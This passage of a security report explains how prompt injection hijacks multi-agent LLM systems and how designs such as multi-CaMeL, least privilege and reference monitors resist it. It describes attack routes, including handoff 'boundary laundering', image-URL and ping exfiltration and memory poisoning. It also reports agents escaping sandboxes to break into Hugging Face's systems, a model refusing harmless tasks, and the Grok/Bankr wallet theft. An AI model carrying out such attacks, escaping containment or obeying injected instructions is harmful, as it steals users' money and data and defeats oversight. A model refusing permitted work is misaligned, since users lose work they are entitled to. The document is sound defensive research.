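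Consulting the planner again after every step doesn't solve this, because the planner still has no access to what the reader read. Foerster and colleagues tried this approach with Fides, a system that plans one action at a time. Fides completed about as many tasks as their CaMeL version, but its token overhead was 29.6 times the undefended agent's use, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version.

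A plan can also be so flexible that it no longer protects anything. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's privileged model solved it by writing a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The plan therefore included every tool, and whoever wrote the file could choose any of them. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off. CaMeL's own evaluation had recorded a successful attack on a similar task, in which a document directed a payment. In such cases the user has told the agent to obey the document, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider them outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

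For the delivered program, a better solution is to let the quarantined part explore. Jacob and colleagues did this in their bug-fixing agent, whose quarantined part could run commands only on its own copy of the code. A separate planner agent, which never saw the bug report, used the restricted output to write several repair plans. The privileged agent then started from a clean copy with only that output and the best plan. A screening agent could likewise install and test the program on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and no money, then return a pass or fail. The hidden instruction might take over that machine completely, but there would be nothing on it worth stealing, and the firm would delete the machine after the test.

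## Does the protection survive when one agent hands work to another?

The protection often fails at the handover because the receiving agent treats the incoming message as its user's request. CaMeL keeps the translator's file away from the model that plans the tool calls, but that model has to read the request. If another agent wrote the request and pasted in the part of the file that contains the hidden instruction, the planning model reads that instruction too.

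### Three protected agents and one leak

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator took the user's request and delegated the work. An SQL agent could query a database of job applicants, and a notification agent could send emails and post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user asked for a summary of the applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The run went like this:

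1. The orchestrator's privileged model wrote a short program that would get the data from the SQL agent, have the quarantined model summarise it, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The SQL agent ran one query and returned the result, including the planted instruction. Both agents stored it as a variable that neither privileged model read.
3. The orchestrator's program put the summary, which still carried the instruction, into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
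4. The notification agent received that sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read all of it. The model wrote a program that posted the summary on Slack and also emailed it to the outside address.

The orchestrator and the SQL agent followed the same plans with and without the planted instruction, so an inspector who looked only at those two would have found nothing wrong. This is boundary laundering, and the firm could cause it with two lines of code:

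```
findings = screening_agent("Check translator A's file and report.")
bookkeeping_agent(f"Pay the agreed fee if this is positive: {findings}")
```

If the findings contain the line about $5,000, the bookkeeping agent's privileged model reads it as part of the firm's request.

Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that depend on hijacking the agent that reads the hostile text. In an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, text in a public database makes an SQL agent query a private database. When Peters-Gill and colleagues protected every agent with CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials is a small sample, but CaMeL's design also rules out this attack, because text returned by the first query can't add a second query to the plan.

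### Why more careful delegation isn't enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that the leak follows from letting agents delegate freely, rather than from one carelessly written request. They prove a version of this claim using control-flow integrity, a concept from software security.

A system's control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines each call from the results of earlier ones. An agent or a team has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select a branch of the plan but can't add one.

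The proof covers teams arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the top one has a single parent. The parent calls the agent as it would call a tool, and the agent treats the parent as its user. The proof also needs an "expressivity assumption" about what the agents can do, which has two parts:

- For every tool an agent has, some instruction makes it call that tool and return the result.
- For every pair of tools, some instruction makes it call the first and then send the second something that depends on the first one's result. An agent below it counts as a tool, and the two tools may be the same.

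Most useful agents probably meet both conditions. Peters-Gill and colleagues then claim that a tree of two or more agents, with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property. In their proof, they consider an agent that has such a tool, which must have either a child or a parent.

Suppose first that the agent has a child agent. By the second part of the assumption, some instruction makes the agent call the untrusted tool and use the result to write its request to the child. The child then bases its plan on a request that an outsider helped write. One example is a screening agent that reads the translator's file and gives orders to a bookkeeping agent.

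Untrusted text can come back to the agent as its user's instruction if the agent has a parent, meaning another agent that calls it. This happens when one instruction makes the agent return the untrusted result to the parent, and another makes the parent call the agent again with a request built from its first answer. For example, the firm's orchestrator could ask the screening agent for comments on the translation, then tell it to "resolve the following points" and paste in the comments. Two agents are enough for this to happen, even if only one of them has any tools.

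The claim is only that at least one instruction exposes the team. It does not establish that every instruction does, or that a model will obey the text it receives. Restricting verdicts to "pass" or "fail" avoids most of the danger, because the orchestrator can then build only two different requests from the answer.

### One channel for instructions and another for data

The repair that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents in two. The first part is an instruction in ordinary language, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The second is a set of named values that this model can't see. Its program can fetch a value when it runs and pass it to a tool or to the quarantined model. The firm's second line of code would become:

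```
bookkeeping_agent(
    message="Pay the agreed fee for job 17 if the result is 'pass'.",
    variables={"result": findings},
)
```

Multi-CaMeL adds two rules to CaMeL's interpreter. The first is that the instruction must not depend on any tool output, so the interpreter would reject the firm's original line. The second is that when values in the data channel pass to the next agent, they keep their provenance, the record of where they came from.

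The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The top agent plans from the user's words alone, so the instructions it can give its children depend only on trusted information. The same is then true of the children's plans and of every plan further down the tree. The second rule lets a policy such as "never take a payment amount from a supplier's file" still work after several handoffs.

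### What the repair adds

Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from the AgentDojo benchmark to test multi-CaMeL. They divided the tools in each of its four settings among two to four specialised agents and put an orchestrator above them. In the banking setting, for example, one agent handles payments, another reads files and a third manages the account. They paired each user task with each attack goal in its setting, which gave 949 attacks for each combination of model and defence.

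| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately accounts for 12.7 of the 12.9 percentage points of improvement. Multi-CaMeL adds the other 0.2 points by stopping about nine more attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering.

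The gap may still matter, because the benchmark uses standard attack texts that nobody had rewritten to exploit a handover. A translator who knows that a bookkeeping agent will receive the screening agent's findings can address his text to that agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly say that GPT-5.5's perfect score without any defence may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for it.

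To measure how much the protection reduced task completion, they ran tests without attacks on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They first removed 29 impossible tasks from AssetOpsBench.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
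| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Protecting each agent separately also causes most of the drop in task completion. It lowers the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowers it by another 3.2. On MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL lowers it by a further 8.7 points on average. Fable 5 scored low there partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

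On AssetOpsBench, the extra loss from multi-CaMeL was modest for the two strongest models, averaging 0.85 points, but GPT-4.1 lost a further 16.1 points. With 112 tasks, the standard error of that 16.1-point difference is about 6.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest and point out that the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap for every model on this benchmark, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real.

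Most failures happened because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In others, an agent couldn't find what its parent had asked for, so it returned something similar, such as figures for a different period, and the parent's program continued anyway. A screening agent could approve the wrong version of a contract this way.

One run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success raises doubt about the completion rates. The user had asked for feedback on two people's websites. With CaMeL in each agent, an instruction planted on the sites made the Slack agent send a colleague a malicious link. With multi-CaMeL, the agent sent no link, but the orchestrator wrote its feedback into the program before fetching either page, and praised the "clean design" of a site whose text contained only the owner's name and email address. A screening agent that worked like this would approve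 a translation without reading it. If the benchmark's scoring accepts such answers, the completion rates are too high.

In the same run, the orchestrator took the owner's email address from her website and had the Slack agent invite that address to the workspace. Anyone able to edit the page could have chosen who got the invitation. Multi-CaMeL keeps a record of where the address came from, which a policy would need to block the invitation, but the experiments ran with no policies.

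### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only trees, in which each agent has at most one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the method could extend to an agent with several parents, as long as the agent doesn't carry untrusted text from one parent's job into the next. They leave open what happens when agents talk as equals, share a memory or pass messages in a loop.

The current software may also fall short of the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a variable marked as trusted even when its value depends on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, so such a value might get into the instruction channel.

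Both agents in a handover have to follow the protocol. The firm can impose it on its own orchestrator, screening agent and bookkeeping agent, but not on the translator's agent. The firm therefore has to treat everything the translator's agent sends as tool output, including requests and claims about who approved what.

### Do agents obey one another too readily?

Boundary laundering would do less damage if agents were suspicious of each other's messages. The best-known evidence that they aren't is *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025), which tested whether 18 models would install malware. Seventeen did when the command came in the user's prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

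The last result is weaker evidence of special trust in other agents than it seems. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once in up to 18 runs, so the figures don't show how often it obeyed. Fifteen of the models failed all three tests, so the evidence for special trust comes only from the remaining three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4), which resisted at least one of the other routes but obeyed the agent. The receiving agent's only job was also to carry out the calling agent's instructions, so it may have obeyed because of that role and not because the instructions came from another agent.

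*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, had more mixed results. It tested six models on 49 harmful requests, first with a single agent and then with a principal that could delegate to a subordinate. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the requests alone. In a pair, the subordinate fully carried out what it received in 77.6% of tasks. GPT-5's rate was 22.5% alone and 61.2% as the subordinate of a more permissive model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% in a pair, and Kimi K2.5's fell slightly.

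The two settings differed in more than whether there was a second agent. Ying and colleagues put the principal under pressure to finish, such as a deadline. The subordinate saw only the instruction it received, and they counted full execution of that instruction even if the principal had made it safer. When GPT-5 filled both roles, the principal preserved the harmful intent in 2.0% of tasks, but the subordinate's full-execution rate was 36.7%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the principal often failed to remove the harm, but some of the executed instructions may have been harmless.

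In the tests with tools, which are harder to dismiss, the subordinate made a malicious tool call in 65.3% of tasks with DeepSeek, 34.7% with GPT-5 and none with Claude. Obedience to other agents therefore depends heavily on the model. The bookkeeping agent would be in a similar position to these subordinates. It would see an order to pay but not the file that prompted it, so it would have less reason to be suspicious.

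One remedy is to tell the receiving agent, with a label, that the message comes from an untrusted source. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested this with messages sent through A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents. A2A puts the sender's identity in the header of the web request, not in the message itself, so the model depends on the surrounding software for information about the sender. The test messages tried to make the agent install a program that would send out private data. With a strongly worded label, the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse fell by 56 to 61 percentage points. Weaker labels produced a quarter to a half of that reduction.

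The label helped less when the attacker added a line that made the message appear to come from the agent's own user. The agent's memory had a larger effect than any label. Records of earlier successes made the agent more likely to go along with the attack, and records of failures made it less likely. A dishonest translator might therefore do better by first completing a few honest jobs.

### Where a relayed instruction stops

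In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined where in a chain a planted instruction disappears. In their main relay test, one agent read a web page and wrote a summary to a shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report. The instruction contained a random code, so the researchers could check whether it had reached the first agent, the shared memory, the second agent and finally an outgoing message.

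With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3, the code got through all four stages every time. GPT-5-mini wrote the code to the shared memory in 3 of 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 read the instruction but left the code out of the summary in all 40 of their runs, so the second agent never saw it.

Wang and Zhang then mixed the models, using a PDF instead of a web page. When Haiku wrote the summary, the code never reached the shared memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it and Haiku was the second agent, the code ended up in the outgoing message in two of three runs. Haiku may be better at filtering what it writes than what it reads from another agent. Three runs are too few to establish that, and the 95% confidence interval for the two-in-three rate is 21% to 94%.

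If the pattern holds, the firm should use its most resistant model for the agent that writes the summaries, as Wang and Zhang recommend. But their test tracks only a code, so a summary that dropped the code but kept the claim that certified translations require a deposit would count as clean. The attack texts were also blunt, and the models tested are no longer current.

Wang and Zhang also tried a keyword filter on everything the first agent wrote to memory. It stopped every attack in the PDF runs, but in the web-page runs GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek still carried out the attack every time. The web-page results contradict Wang and Zhang's conclusion that the filter works for all the routes they tested.

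It may also matter whether the first agent copies an instruction word for word. As the second agent, GPT-4o-mini ignored the visible instruction in all three runs when another copy of GPT-4o-mini had written the summary, but followed it in all three when DeepSeek had written it. Wang and Zhang suspect that DeepSeek copied the instruction exactly while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. A screening agent could cause the same problem if it rejects a file and quotes the hidden instruction as its reason, because the next agent would then receive the attack intact. Reporting only "hidden text on page 12" would be safer.

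### What a signature on a message proves

Signatures might protect the handoff, since the bookkeeping agent could refuse any message that the screening agent hasn't signed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine. The signature on a user's message covers the user's identity, the session, a fingerprint of the content, the time and a random number that is valid only once. The receiving software rejects a message if the signature doesn't match, if the message is older than a set limit (300 seconds by default), or if the random number has appeared before. An outsider without the key therefore can't alter a message, invent one or resend an old one.

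*PCM* (2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents. It proves that, if nobody can forge a signature without the key, a valid signature means the signer signed exactly those bytes on behalf of the agent and run named in the message. The proof doesn't cover why the agent's model wrote them. If the translator's file hijacks the screening agent, the agent can still use the same signing software, so its order to pay $5,000 will carry a valid signature.

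For payments, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires signatures on the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added one factual claim about stock or a product's lineage to a merchant's listing. In 73.3% of attempts against a Gemini Flash-Lite model, the claim made the shopping agent switch from the cheaper item to a more expensive one, and the cart still passed every check. According to AP2's security document, "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers".

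This makes it hard to interpret the earlier result that only 2.8% of attacks between agents succeeded when the agents signed their messages. Paul and Nandy explain the low rate by saying that injected instructions can't forge a signature. But one of the attacks in that group comes from a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, which it would sign as usual. Its messages may have lacked valid signatures in the test, or the defence's other part, a record of everyone who contributed to a message, may have stopped them. Either way, the 2.8% shouldn't be taken as the success rate for an attacker who has hijacked the sender.

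Signatures are still useful after something has gone wrong, because they show which agent sent what. *HDP* (2026) describes its protocol, which records who delegated a task to whom, as a tool for accountability and not a complete defence against injection. It cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

It matters to the firm which part of the system fills in each field of the signed approval. *PCM* draws this distinction for human approvals. A field stating that a person approved an action is reliable if the signing software sets it after that person answers, but a model can write the same words in the body of a message even if no one has approved the action.

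Suppose the screening agent's approval of the translation contains a job number, a fingerprint of the file, a verdict and a comment. Ordinary software should fill in the job number and the fingerprint, so that a hijacked model can't attach the approval to another job or to a file it never read. The model writes the verdict and the comment after reading the translator's text, so both remain untrusted even if the approval has a valid signature. The bookkeeping agent should take its instruction from the firm, which can decide before anyone opens the file that the agent will pay the agreed $200 if the verdict for this job is "pass". The comment can go straight to an employee, so that an instruction in it to pay $5,000 would never reach the model that plans the payment.

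## What authority should it hold, and what should enforce the limits?

The translator will sometimes hijack the screening agent, so the firm should give the agent only the authority that the firm could tolerate him using. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each program or user gets only the permissions its task requires.

Even the limits of an agent's task are easy to misjudge. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a contract.

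The guide recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The firm's agent can currently empty a wallet and leak a mailbox, but the worst it should be able to do is give one wrong verdict.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The screening agent has all three, so the hidden line could be an instruction to find the firm's letters from its bank and email them to the translator.

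People easily overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. Any tool that makes a web request can leak data. For example, an agent can put stolen text into the address of an image, and loading the image sends the text to whoever runs the server. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found such flaws, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data could take. But a firm that combines tools from several suppliers may have no vendor who can do this for it.

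Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrusted input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent should start a new session with an empty context window or work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta also allows a one-way switch. An agent may browse the web without private data and then gain access to internal systems, if software cuts off its outside communication at that point.

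A screening agent has to read strangers' work, so it can't give up A (processing untrusted input) and must give up B (access to sensitive systems or private data) or C (changing state or communicating externally). Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that A and C can do harm together even without private data. For example, an agent that has no access to the mailbox but can write to bidders in the firm's name could tell the two honest translators that they have lost the job. The screening agent should therefore give up C completely, and as much of B as it can.

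### Dividing up the authority

In the contract example, the firm could divide the agent's present authority like this:

| What the agent has now | What it keeps | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The contract and one delivery, as files | A mail program that saves translators' attachments and sends standard messages to addresses in the firm's records |
| Wallet | Nothing | A separate payment service |
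| Web access | A read-only copy of the dictionaries and legal glossaries it needs | A download program that fetches them from a fixed list of sites before the job starts |
| Memory | Nothing once the job ends | A database of verdicts that ordinary software fills in |

The agent can now read two documents and return a verdict. If the translator hijacks it, he can read only the contract and the translation, which he already has. An agent that reads a losing bidder's self-description doesn't need access to the contract.

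The components in the last column hold all the dangerous authority, but none of them uses a language model to read the translator's text. The mail program still has to process his attachment, and a bug in the program could let him break in, but programmers know how to find and fix such bugs.

The firm does lose some convenience. The agent can no longer search the mailbox for whether the client wanted British spelling, so an employee has to put that in the request. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring tasks such as updating a calendar every day. OpenAI warns that users may turn to less controlled tools if the limits get in their way. The inconvenience should be small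 for checking translations, which takes the same few inputs every time, and much larger for a general assistant.

### Limits outside the model

The firm shouldn't leave these limits to the agent's instructions, which the translator's text can override. A Frontier Model Forum brief recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, such as limits on tools and network access that no text in the context window can change. Classifiers can supplement these controls. The brief draws on discussions with security experts and reports no tests of its own.

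*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues on theoretical grounds that designers shouldn't assume an agent's model is honest, just as an operating system doesn't assume that the programs it runs are honest. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, should check every requested action against a policy before the action runs. This works only if no action can bypass the monitor (known as complete mediation) and the agent can't alter the monitor or the policy.

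A second language model would be a poor reference monitor. Nobody can state exactly which actions it will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy. Attackers can also tune a text to get past both the agent and the second model.

For the screening agent, ordinary software can enforce the limits in four places.

The firm can issue credentials for each task. In the scheme OpenAI describes, a new task gets a token that records who started it and what it may do. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action, and keeps them out of the context window. For job 17, a credential might allow the agent to read two files and write one verdict within 30 minutes. The expiry protects against someone who steals the credential and tries it the next day. It does little against the hidden line, which takes effect while the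 credential is still valid, so the narrow scope matters more. Stopping a hijacked agent requires both ending the task and revoking its credentials, because ending the task may leave a credential valid, and revoking the credential may not stop work already under way.

If the agent needs any network access, the firm can limit that access to an allowlist of destinations. A list of commands considered harmless isn't enough, as an attack on Claude Code showed. A code file contained a hidden instruction to read secret keys and pass them to `ping`, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but it ran `ping` without asking. `ping` looks up the other machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

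Delivered programs should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as the test machine described earlier, but a sandbox can still leave an indirect way out. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct internet connections but let them use a shared service for installing software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, that service could make web requests on the agents' behalf, and its writable storage let agents in separate sandboxes exchange messages. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. The package service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A firm testing a delivered program will also need packages, but it can download them beforehand and give the sandbox a read-only copy and no network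 access.

Finally, the firm can start a fresh instance of the agent for each bid and each deliverable. Otherwise, one injection can affect many jobs. In an attack called SpAIware, a hostile document or website planted instructions in the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker in the address of an invisible image. If a screening agent keeps notes, an injection could similarly make it record that this translator's work needs no further checks.

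A fresh instance starts with an empty context window, no notes and a clean disk, and the software deletes it after the verdict. It must leave nothing that a later instance will read as text. The firm can keep a history in the verdict database, which holds only job numbers, names from the firm's own records and fixed verdicts. It is safer to give that history to the software that decides who may bid than to the model that reads the files, because the tests of messages between agents suggested that a record of past successes can make a model more willing to go along with an attack.

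### Three mechanisms and their open problems

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three general mechanisms and explains why none of them is ready for every kind of agent.

One defence is to separate instructions from data, as processors do when they block code from running in memory reserved for data. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to tell the two apart. A complete ban on following instructions in data would also stop an agent from learning how to use a new tool from its documentation. And separation wouldn't stop false values, as the invoice example showed.

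Another safeguard is a least-privilege sandbox with a policy that someone can verify. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and can change along the way. Something has to translate "don't share anything sensitive" into rules that software can enforce. Existing systems usually have a language model do this, with no guarantee that the rules match the request. A screening agent largely avoids the problem because every job needs the same permissions. The firm can write the policy once by hand and fill in the file names for each job.

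The remaining mechanism, information flow control, uses labels like CaMeL's tags to track the source of each value. When a model reads several sources at once, to be safe we must assume that its output depends on all of them. After a few steps, every value carries every label, and the labels no longer help with any decision. The established solution is to allow specific exceptions. The screening agent's verdict will always carry the translator's label, so the firm needs a rule that accepts the verdict only for releasing the agreed $200.

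As evidence, the paper analyses 11 real attacks on agents, all of which involved an insecure flow of information. Its summary table also attributes six of them to excessive privilege, although the text adds a seventh, SpAIware. But nobody rebuilt the 11 products to test whether the mechanisms would have stopped the attacks.

The paper also responds to the objection that a capable enough agent will break out of any sandbox. It attributes the Hugging Face incident to incomplete protection, not to a failure of containment itself. That is a fair reading of this incident, but any breakout could be explained the same way, so the argument doesn't help a designer judge when protection is complete. Designers can be more confident in the protection around an agent that needs two files and no network than around one that needs a large shared service.

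### Which actions do the controls check?

Complete mediation is hard to achieve because agents can act in many ways besides calling a tool. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and works out which of them a control can check from different positions, such as a gateway or the kernel. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to reach files and the network.

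| Position of the control | Paths it always checks | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls sent over the web | 1 | The full content of those calls |
| Gateway for local tool calls too, with direct network access blocked | 3 (and 1 more blocked) | The full content of those calls |
| The agent's own software | 5 | Tool names, arguments and the session |
| Kernel | Up to 13 | File names and network addresses, but not which tool is acting |

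Five paths bypass every control above the kernel. For example, a tool may write directly to a file, leave a process running after the call ends, or add a task to the system's scheduler. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified place their controls at the positions with narrower coverage.

They then ran 15 test actions under each arrangement, replaying them without a model so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what really happened. With controls both in the agent's software and at a gateway, every tool call was checked. But eight other actions, which included writing files, starting processes and accessing credentials, took effect without a check.

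ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the test, checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. A kernel-level control can monitor only operations for which it has a hook, and ActPlane lacked some of the necessary hooks. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a control in that position could check, not a measured result. The test actions also covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis alone. An action counts as "checked" if the control detects it, even if the control then makes the wrong decision.

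This is a reason for the firm to take authority away from the agent, not just monitor how the agent uses it. An agent that has no credential for the wallet, and can't reach one, can't pay by any of the 15 paths. Where the agent must keep some authority, OpenAI recommends placing the control as close as possible to the effect. A payment service can check every request it receives, whichever path the request took.

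### What a proof can guarantee

Some researchers want to prove that a guardrail works instead of testing it against known attacks. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits each action as a form with fixed fields, and a program with no language model turns the form into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the formula, the current state and a set of fixed rules can all be true together. If they can't, the system blocks the action.

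In one example, *o* is the total the agent has sent so far, ℓ is the daily limit and *p* is the agent's privilege level. They start at *o* = 0, ℓ = 500 and *p* = 1, and there are two rules:

- *o* ≤ ℓ
- If ℓ ≠ 500, then *p* ≥ 10.

Suppose a hijacked agent tries to send 600 in three payments of 200. The first two bring *o* to 200 and then 400. The third would bring it to 600 and break the first rule, so the system blocks it. If the agent tries to raise the limit instead, it breaks the second rule because its privilege level is only 1.

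The proof is by induction. The starting state obeys the rules, and the system runs an action only if the next state will obey them too, so every state the system can reach obeys them. This depends on three assumptions:

- The form describes everything that the action will actually do.
- The agent can't change the rules or the recorded state.
- Every action goes through the check.

The third assumption is complete mediation again, and *guardscope* shows how easily a real system can violate it.

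In the transfer tests with five models, the guardrail blocked every attack and no honest transactions. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A language model used as a judge was right between 43.3% and 100% of the time, depending on which model ran the agent. Simple rules that checked each payment separately were right only 50% of the time with four of the five models, because they missed payments split into small parts. This comparison makes the solver look more necessary than it is, since a simple rule that kept a running total would also have caught the split payments. A solver is more useful when many rules interact.

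In a second scenario, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. Once the agent had read the data, the system marked its session and refused to let it reconnect to the outside, much like the one-way switch that Meta allows. Wu and colleagues present both scenarios as illustrations, not statistical evidence.

They also concede that the proof covers only the rules someone thought to write. Neither rule in the transfer example mentions the recipient, so the hijacked agent could still send 500 to the attacker and the proof would hold.

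### What the person must see

Some actions will fall outside the firm's written rules, and a person will have to decide on them. The agent shouldn't write the request for approval, because a hijacked agent can make a theft sound routine. It might ask, "Approve the refundable certification deposit for job 17?" Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked can leave out the important part, as the orchestrator did when it gave its user a confident summary that didn't mention the deleted file.

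OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Ordinary software should take these details from the action that will run and add the relevant facts from the firm's records. The employee would then read: "Send $5,000 to an account the firm has never paid. The agreed price for job 17 is $200, payable to a different account." The approval screen can include the agent's explanation if it is labeled as written after the agent read an outsider's file. The approval should cover only one payment of that amount to that account. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could change the payment after the employee clicks "yes".

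Approval can also come too late. If the agent has already read private email, refusing to let it send a message doesn't undo the reading, and the data may still leave by another route.

There is little evidence on how often people approve requests by habit. Meta says its rule can fail if people confirm requests blindly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who passively click through requests may create an "illusion of oversight", but it gives no figures and says user fatigue needs further study. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes two of its 11 attacks partly to human error. In the router study, most of the exposed coding sessions ran without asking for approval, though people who use insecure routers may be unusually careless.

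Developers are also relying less on constant human approval. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a model assesses the agent's actions. That may be better than having a person who approves everything, but OpenAI advises against relying on a model's assessment alone for effects that must never happen automatically.

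The employee is more likely to review approval requests carefully if they are rare. If the firm handles 50 translations a month and each takes ten tool calls, approving every call means 500 requests a month. If software handles the agreed payments and asks only about exceptions, there may be two or three. The employee must also be able to judge what the screen shows. Someone who doesn't read the target language can't confirm that a translation is accurate, but can spot a wrong account number.

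## How can money be kept out of a hijacked screener's reach?

In May 2026, thieves twice took cryptocurrency from wallets on Bankr, a service whose AI agent trades and sends tokens on a user's plain-text request. Reports often conflate the two thefts, but only the first has a confirmed cause. In the first theft, the agent treated another model's public post as an order to pay.

### Two thefts from Bankr wallets

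Bankr creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it on the social network X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts from an X account, so it had a wallet, and whoever controlled the account also controlled the wallet.

The first theft happened in early May. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user reportedly began by sending Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* lists this as a step that expanded the wallet's access. The user then asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and relay it to Bankr's bot. Grok publicly replied with the decoded message, which was an order to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the thief's wallet, and Bankr sent them. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the tokens' value at about $174,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit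 Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's team confirmed that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". The details about the membership token and the Morse code come from outside reports. Grok may have done nothing unusual, since translating Morse code is an ordinary request. Bankr was vulnerable because it treated anything Grok's account posted as what the account's owner wanted, which made the theft a case of boundary laundering.

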